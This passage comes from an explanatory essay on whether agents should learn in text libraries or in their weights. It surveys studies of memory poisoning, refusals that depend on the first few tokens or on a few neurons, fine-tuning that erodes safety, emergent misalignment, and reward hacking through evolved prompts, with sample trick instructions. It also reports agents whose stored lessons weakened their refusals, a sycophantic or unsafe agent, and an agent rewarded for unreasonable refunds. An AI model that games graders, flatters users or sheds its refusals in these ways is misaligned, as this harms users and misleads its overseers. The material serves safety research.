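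Developers can store and retrieve less, but that gives up some of the benefit of a library. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving freely helps agents on long jobs but also exposes them to more attacks. It also found that defences designed for malicious messages in a single session gave only partial protection. One reason may be that saving a message hides where it came from. An agent can treat a sentence in a customer's email as untrusted, but if software later injects the same sentence as a learned strategy, nothing marks it as different from the other strategies.

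Developers copy files from one another in public skill collections. If someone tampers with a popular skill, correcting the original won't necessarily correct the copies.

### Safety training that stops at the first words

Behaviour trained into the weights remains when software leaves a sentence out of the prompt, but it can be shallower than it looks. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training. On harmful requests, the two versions' token probabilities differed most in the first few tokens of the answer and much less after that.

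This is enough to make a model look safe, because a refusal that has begun usually continues. When the researchers started the answers of two base models with no safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A model can therefore get most of the reward in training by making such openings more likely.

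The trained models almost never gave harmful answers unless the first few words of the answer already complied with a harmful request, in which case they did so more than half the time. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that start out harmful and then return to a refusal. On-policy distillation similarly trains a model to recover from its own mistakes.

More recent work has found another kind of shallowness, in that refusals depend heavily on a few thousand of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network. People who download an open-weight model can switch these off and leave its other abilities almost intact. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually disabled these neurons during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse using others. They report consistent improvements in four models from Google, Meta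 and Alibaba, with some attacks succeeding up to 90% less often.

Neither result shows that all trained values are shallow. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its training mostly taught it which responses people preferred. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason from a policy before it answers, which should affect more than the opening words of the answer.

### Erosion and emergent misalignment

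Safety training can also wear away when someone trains the model again. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured how often it then complied with harmful requests:

| Updates to the weights | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The opening tokens changed most, which helps explain the speed. The paper also cites studies in which training on harmless data made models less safe, so a company could cause some of this damage by accident. Limiting how far training can move the probabilities of the first few tokens reduced the harm. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not consider attacks by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether spreading refusals across more neurons would protect a model from further training.

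Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

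The broader misalignment disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant that deceives users, and the request for a class example removed the deception. In another version of the experiment, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Ordinary testing would miss this, just as it would miss a planted entry that takes effect only in certain situations.

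Fine-tuning the shop's agent on examples from an employee who misled customers about refunds could make it less honest about deliveries too. The damage may be reversible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour by training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples. But the shop would first have to discover the problem, and it may not think to check what the agent says about deliveries after training it on refunds.

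Narrow examples of bad behaviour can cause broad misalignment through the prompt as well as through weight updates. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time when their prompts contained 64 such examples. A library that stores full records of past attempts could therefore spread bad behaviour from one subject to others, though removing the records from the prompt would end their direct influence.

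### Which failures belong to which method

Only stored text can fail because software doesn't supply it or a summary leaves it out. Behaviour trained into weights has a different weakness, which is that later fine-tuning can erode it. Fine-tuning affects a library only indirectly, when it makes the model worse at following the library's entries.

Other failures affect both strategy libraries and weight updates. A persuasive user can get around a written rule or a trained refusal, and a false lesson can enter through a memory or a set of training examples. A lesson stored either way can also change behaviour on other subjects, as the experiments on emergent misalignment show. Stored text is often easier to repair, because an engineer can delete a planted entry and any entries that copied it, but cannot simply delete a bad habit from the weights.

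Using two safeguards can help when they fail for different reasons. If the shop's agent skips the date check 10% of the time despite a written rule, and a separate program that blocks early refunds fails 5% of the time, independent failures would let through 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of early refunds. A written rule and a trained habit in the same model are less independent, because one persuasive message can defeat both. For an action as costly as a refund, the shop should put the final check in software that the customer's message cannot influence.

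## What people can read, check and undo

An engineer can delete a planted entry only after finding it. Letta and the ACE paper both argue that storing lessons as text makes this oversight easier, because people can read a lesson before an agent uses it. How much that helps depends on how closely the agent's behaviour follows the wording, and on whether anyone has time to read the entries.

### What a written record allows

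Suppose the shop's library stores each entry with its date, its earlier wordings and the conversation it came from. In March, one entry reads "Look up the purchase date before promising a refund." In April, the model adds "unless the customer is upset". A comparison tool highlights the five new words. An engineer opens the source conversation, in which an angry customer got a refund on an old kettle and gave the shop five stars. The engineer can see why the model drew this lesson, decide it is a bad one and restore the March wording.

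Comparing two copies of a model's weights gives only a long list of changed numbers, so developers have to test the model to find out what an update did.

Text libraries don't provide all of this automatically. An ACE entry has an identifier and two counters, so the shop would have to record the entry's source separately. When EvoLib merges two entries, the result has more than one source. Deleting an entry can also come too late to undo its effects. After a month of the April rule, the model may have written more entries about being generous because other customers were happy, and these remain when the engineer removes the first. Restoring the whole library to its March state would remove them, but also every good lesson added since.

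### Instructions for pleasing a grader

A system that learns from scores tends to keep whatever raises them, including tricks that don't do the job well. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. If the shop scored its agent by customer ratings, "Offer a refund before the customer asks" could become one of the highest-scoring entries in its strategy library. Training on the same ratings would push the weights towards the same behaviour, but there would be no written strategy for people to find.

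In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll measured how often such tricks appear in the text. They used GEPA, so their results concern single evolved prompts, not libraries of entries. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompts. Each of the three tasks had a deliberately flawed grader:

- **Hinted MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a hidden tag, and the grader rewards the hinted answer.
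- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about delusional ideas. Notes on past conversations reveal whether each user trusts AI uncritically. The grader rewards agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical ones a sensible reply.
- **Word Chain** requires the model to link two words through common phrases and then list reasons why its links might be invalid. The grader reads this list and may reject the links, so the model scores better if it doesn't criticise itself.

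The prompts that GEPA found often described the trick explicitly. One contained an instruction to copy the letter from the answer tag whenever a question had such a tag. The model did so on 98% of the hinted questions and scored 0.89 with the flawed grader, although only 39% of its answers were correct. A prompt for Targeted Sycophancy divided users into believers and sceptics and prohibited debunking a believer's ideas. A prompt for Word Chain included the line "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

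Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model on these graders with reinforcement learning and searched its chain of thought for the tricks. When models used a trick often, the evolved prompts stated it more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The size of the difference is uncertain because it is often unclear whether the reasoning discloses a trick. In Targeted Sycophancy, Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a different judge would have raised the rate at which reasoning was found to disclose the trick from 45% to about 75% for the models that used it most.

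The experiment also favoured prompts in two ways. The tricks were simple enough to perform without any reasoning, so they were unlikely to appear in the chain of thought. In most runs, the researchers had also told the prompt-writing model to look for tricks and write them down. Without that instruction, GEPA found the trick much less often in Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain, and only one run in each reached a hacking rate above 60%. In the Word Chain run, a judge found the trick stated in the prompt for 32% of the responses that used it, compared with 93% for runs with the instruction and 1% for reinforcement learning.

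The prompt-writing models seemed to avoid suggesting tricks unless told to, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to the models' safety training. This could be another advantage of learning in text, because a model that writes lessons can refuse to write a bad one, while a gradient update reinforces whatever scores well.

Text can also help people inspect what a model has learned in its weights. When GEPA's prompt writer could see answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning, its Word Chain prompts scored about 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt then describes part of what the model learned in training, but not all of it, because in two of the three tasks no prompt matched the trained model's score.

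A reader of Biddulph's *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), a post about an earlier version of the paper, suggested removing the tricks from a prompt and then distilling the cleaned text into the weights, so that it takes less compute to use. This would add a human check to the plan of learning in text first.

### Removing lines to see what changes

Deleting part of a prompt directly tests whether behaviour follows the text. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the tricks from the evolved prompts and leave the other advice. They described the trick to look for in one version, and in another asked the model to remove anything that exploited a flaw in the grading. The table gives the results for Word Chain, where the true score measures what the researchers actually wanted.

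| Prompt | Responses that used the trick | True score |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote it | 47.0% | 0.39 |
| After removing the described trick | 24.7% | 0.49 |
| After removing anything that looked like exploitation | 43.4% | 0.41 |

Behaviour did follow the text, but on one task the editor needed a description of the trick to remove the right lines. Without it, the editor left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", apparently because it lacked the information that every user in this task asks for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general instruction worked about as well as the specific one. A reviewer at the shop would have the same difficulty with "Keep replies short and don't mention dates", which looks like style advice unless the reviewer knows about the refund period.

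Even the specific edits left some of the behaviour in place. One cause was wording that encouraged a trick without describing it. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience. In Hinted MMLU, describing the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often.

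Instructions that are harmless alone can also do harm together. In an early version of Word Chain, some prompts required the model never to use a weak link and always to make its chain three words long. When it couldn't do both, the model typically used a weak link without mentioning that it was weak. A person checking entries one at a time would miss this conflict. A library of 300 entries has 44,850 pairs, too many for a person to check.

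Sometimes the model ignored an instruction in the system prompt. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the grader rewarded the model for repeating an answer from a fake earlier exchange, but the user's message contained the sentence "Don't anchor on your previous response." The model often followed the user's message instead of the system prompt. With one evolved prompt, deleting the user's sentence raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.87. Across all versions of Hinted MMLU, 30 of the 56 prompts that produced little hacking contained an instruction to hack. A reviewer who read those prompts would have expected much worse behaviour than the model showed.

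A model may also have habits that its prompt doesn't mention. In the early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt contained, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction against self-criticism. If a habit doesn't appear in the library, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent from the weights.

Much of the prompt text had no useful effect. Biddulph and Carroll could cut the prompts for every task to under half their length and keep at least 95% of the score. One prompt for Word Chain shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65. This gives a reviewer less to read and more reason to think that each remaining line matters. EvoLib's comparison of attempts with and without an entry could help reviewers trim a library in the same way, but it measures only whether the entry raises the score, and a trick can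 also raise the score.

### Lessons that weaken refusals

An entry can make an agent less safe without mentioning anything unsafe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that learn from ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They call the harmful changes that arise this way *misevolution*.

Their clearest test of written lessons used SE-Agent, a coding agent that extracts strategies from its past attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and learned for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The researchers then put its strategies in the prompt and gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, a safety benchmark. As a simple remedy, they also tried adding a reminder that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently.

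| What was in the prompt | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No stored strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Strategies from three rounds of work | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The same strategies with the reminder | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The agent refused 87 requests, down from 159, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. For the remaining quarter of requests, the agent neither refused nor produced working malicious code. The reminder recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost from the refusal rate.

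Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily and uncritically on past experience. Alternatively, pages of coding advice may make any request look like another coding problem. The main comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it has no version with unrelated text of similar length. Either way, the decline is too large to dismiss. Someone checking the strategies for signs of malice would probably have approved them.

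A second experiment resembles the invented shop example. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the histories, seven leading models of 2025 made no unsafe choices. With them, the average unsafe rate was 71.8%, and a reminder like the one for SE-Agent reduced it to 51.4%. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. The researchers designed the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

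They also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 rounds, testing it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour looked stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Using the logs, the researchers traced the change to an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60. The agent had received a high rating for it, and then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Being able to trace a change to a particular event is a real benefit of keeping records, but ten requests are too few to detect a small problem. If the agent had already been unsafe 10% of the time, a set of ten tests would have missed it with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

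Weight updates caused similar harm. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they invented, and all of them became less safe. In a 200-step run, the decline was gradual and had no single identifiable cause, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that later learning can erode safety training because it changes the same weights, and nothing protects them.

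SE-Agent's refusals fell although its weights never changed, so keeping the weights fixed is not enough to preserve safe behaviour. It does make the harm easier to undo, because removing the strategies restores the model that refused 99.4% of the requests. For one of the self-trained models, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Its developers could return to the old weights, but they would lose what the model had learned.

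A stored procedure can also look harmless to an engineer who reads all of it. AFlow, a program that searched for a better way to organise a coding agent's work, produced a procedure that makes three attempts and chooses the best. After this change, the agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that chose among the attempts favoured detailed answers, so it could pick code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

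In another case, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. It had worked as intended on customer records, so a review before the reuse would have found little wrong.

### Rules read at the time of use

Companies that screen messages for harmful content face a similar choice. They can train a classifier on a fixed policy, or have a model read the policy each time it checks a message. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that OpenAI released in October 2025 for the second approach.

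A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. It never sees the policy those people followed and has to infer it from the labels. With x for the message, P for the policy and θ for the weights, the two approaches are

label = f_θ(x), for a trained classifier

label = f_θ(x, P), for gpt-oss-safeguard

Developers can change the rules that gpt-oss-safeguard applies by editing the policy P, whereas with a trained classifier they have to relabel examples and change the weights θ. Suppose the shop uses gpt-oss-safeguard to screen its product reviews and decides to allow reviews from people who received a free kettle, provided they mention it. It could add that rule to the policy and apply it to the next review.

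The weights still matter, because OpenAI trained these models to apply whatever policy they are given. It had earlier trained an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models with others that lack this training. In the first column's test, the model is given several policies at once and must label the message correctly under all of them. The other two columns give F1 scores on sets of messages published by OpenAI and outside researchers.

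| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before the special training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Training made models better at applying written rules, and a fairly small model did slightly better than GPT-5 on the first test. But even Safety Reasoner made at least one mistake on nearly half the messages. The test is strict, and small error rates on each policy add up quickly, as they do in tasks with many instructions.

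OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Its report gives no scores for such classifiers, so the size of their advantage is unknown. They are also faster and use less computation. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation. To reduce this share, the company first uses small classifiers to pick out messages on sensitive subjects, and runs Safety Reasoner only on those.

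This combination gives up some flexibility. If a new rule covers a subject that the small classifiers don't recognise, Safety Reasoner will never receive the relevant messages, even if the rule is clear. OpenAI says it can still update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, and that it often starts a launch with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

Developers can also read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* presents as a way to audit decisions. The technical report warns that this reasoning can contain invented content and may not reflect the policy the model was given. If gpt-oss-safeguard rejected a review and cited a rule about free kettles, the shop would know which rule to check, but not whether that rule caused the rejection. The shop could test this by removing the rule and submitting the review again.

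### Who reads the entries

An agent that writes lessons all day is much harder to supervise than a single policy that a person can read carefully before a company starts using it. Suppose the shop's agent has 400 conversations a day and, like ReasoningBank, writes up to three entries after each. If it wrote all 1,200, reading them at 30 seconds each would take ten hours, and that pace wouldn't leave time to open the conversation behind each entry.

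The shop could update its library less often. Training-Free GRPO revised its mathematics library only three times, so a person could have read every version. But with fewer updates, the shop couldn't use a new lesson until the next revision. That delay may matter little for refunds but more for a fault in the payment system.

Another language model could do the reading, but Shao and colleagues found that models can be poor reviewers. They hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a reusable tool. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when explicitly told to assess safety first. Newer models are probably better at this, and a short written lesson is easier to read than a software project. However, the strategies that weakened SE-Agent's refusals contained no malicious line to find.

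For that reason, it makes sense to test the agent's behaviour as well as reading the entries. The shop could run a fixed set of conversations before each new version of the library goes live, including requests that the agent ought to refuse. If a new version causes a particular failure 5% of the time, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 59

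Software can run 59 test conversations overnight, but they only check for failures that somebody thought to test. The shop probably wouldn't have included a customer with a gunshot wound in its tests.

Shao and colleagues recommend such tests before each update, along with a log that nobody can alter, marked safe versions to return to, and human approval for high-stakes actions. They didn't test this combination, and they describe such measures as necessary but not sufficient. Unlike reviewing entries, requiring approval for actions limits the damage even from bad lessons that nobody noticed. For example, an employee might have to confirm every refund above £100.

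### Agents that keep learning after release

The problem grows if agents learn for months without a break. Today, developers can apply safety training and run their tests last, just before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post by the research group Aether on the forum LessWrong, argues that continual learning would take away this advantage, because agents would keep changing after release and testers can't easily recreate months of real experience in advance.

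The post describes agents that learn in readable text as less worrying, as long as the updates can't move behaviour arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. With readable memories, a monitoring system can examine what an agent has learned as well as what it is doing. But the post says text could be more dangerous in one way, because an agent whose personality and goals are in ordinary files could copy them to start new agents without stealing any weights.

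One reader objected that the post had left out *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. The authors agreed that they should have mentioned it and that continual learning makes it more likely, but thought it less central because an agent could also do this during ordinary training.

The same reader suggested, and the authors again agreed, that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its outputs do, and may be harder to fake. This seems plausible for an agent that takes notes only to do its job, but more doubtful if the agent knows that people inspect its notes or if training rewards notes that look good. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI's graders ignore the chain of thought for a similar reason.

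In a companion post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the authors set out four questions for judging how readable a memory system is:

1. Does it store memories in ordinary language or as lists of numbers?
2. Can people tell how the agent finds a memory?
3. Can people detach the memories from the model?
4. Does the agent reason openly about a memory before using it?

The shop's library does well on the first and third. Searching by embeddings makes the second harder, because an engineer can read an entry but can't interpret the numbers used to select it. ReasoningBank addresses the fourth by instructing the agent to discuss each entry before acting, although a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match its actual reasoning.

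Readable memory may not be enough for the most ambitious work. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the first post, doubts that language models can keep inventing new fields of knowledge without human help. He argues that if they can, they will need continual changes to their weights, because a model can't master centuries of unfamiliar ideas from its context alone. According to the companion post, though, an AI office worker may not need to learn this way.

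The paper predicts that future agents will use both text and weights, and calls on researchers to shift the balance towards text. One of its proposals is to put the updates that matter most for safety in the prompt and leave the rest to training. Developers would then have to know in advance which updates matter for safety. That may be hard, because the lessons that weakened SE-Agent's refusals came from fixing ordinary software.
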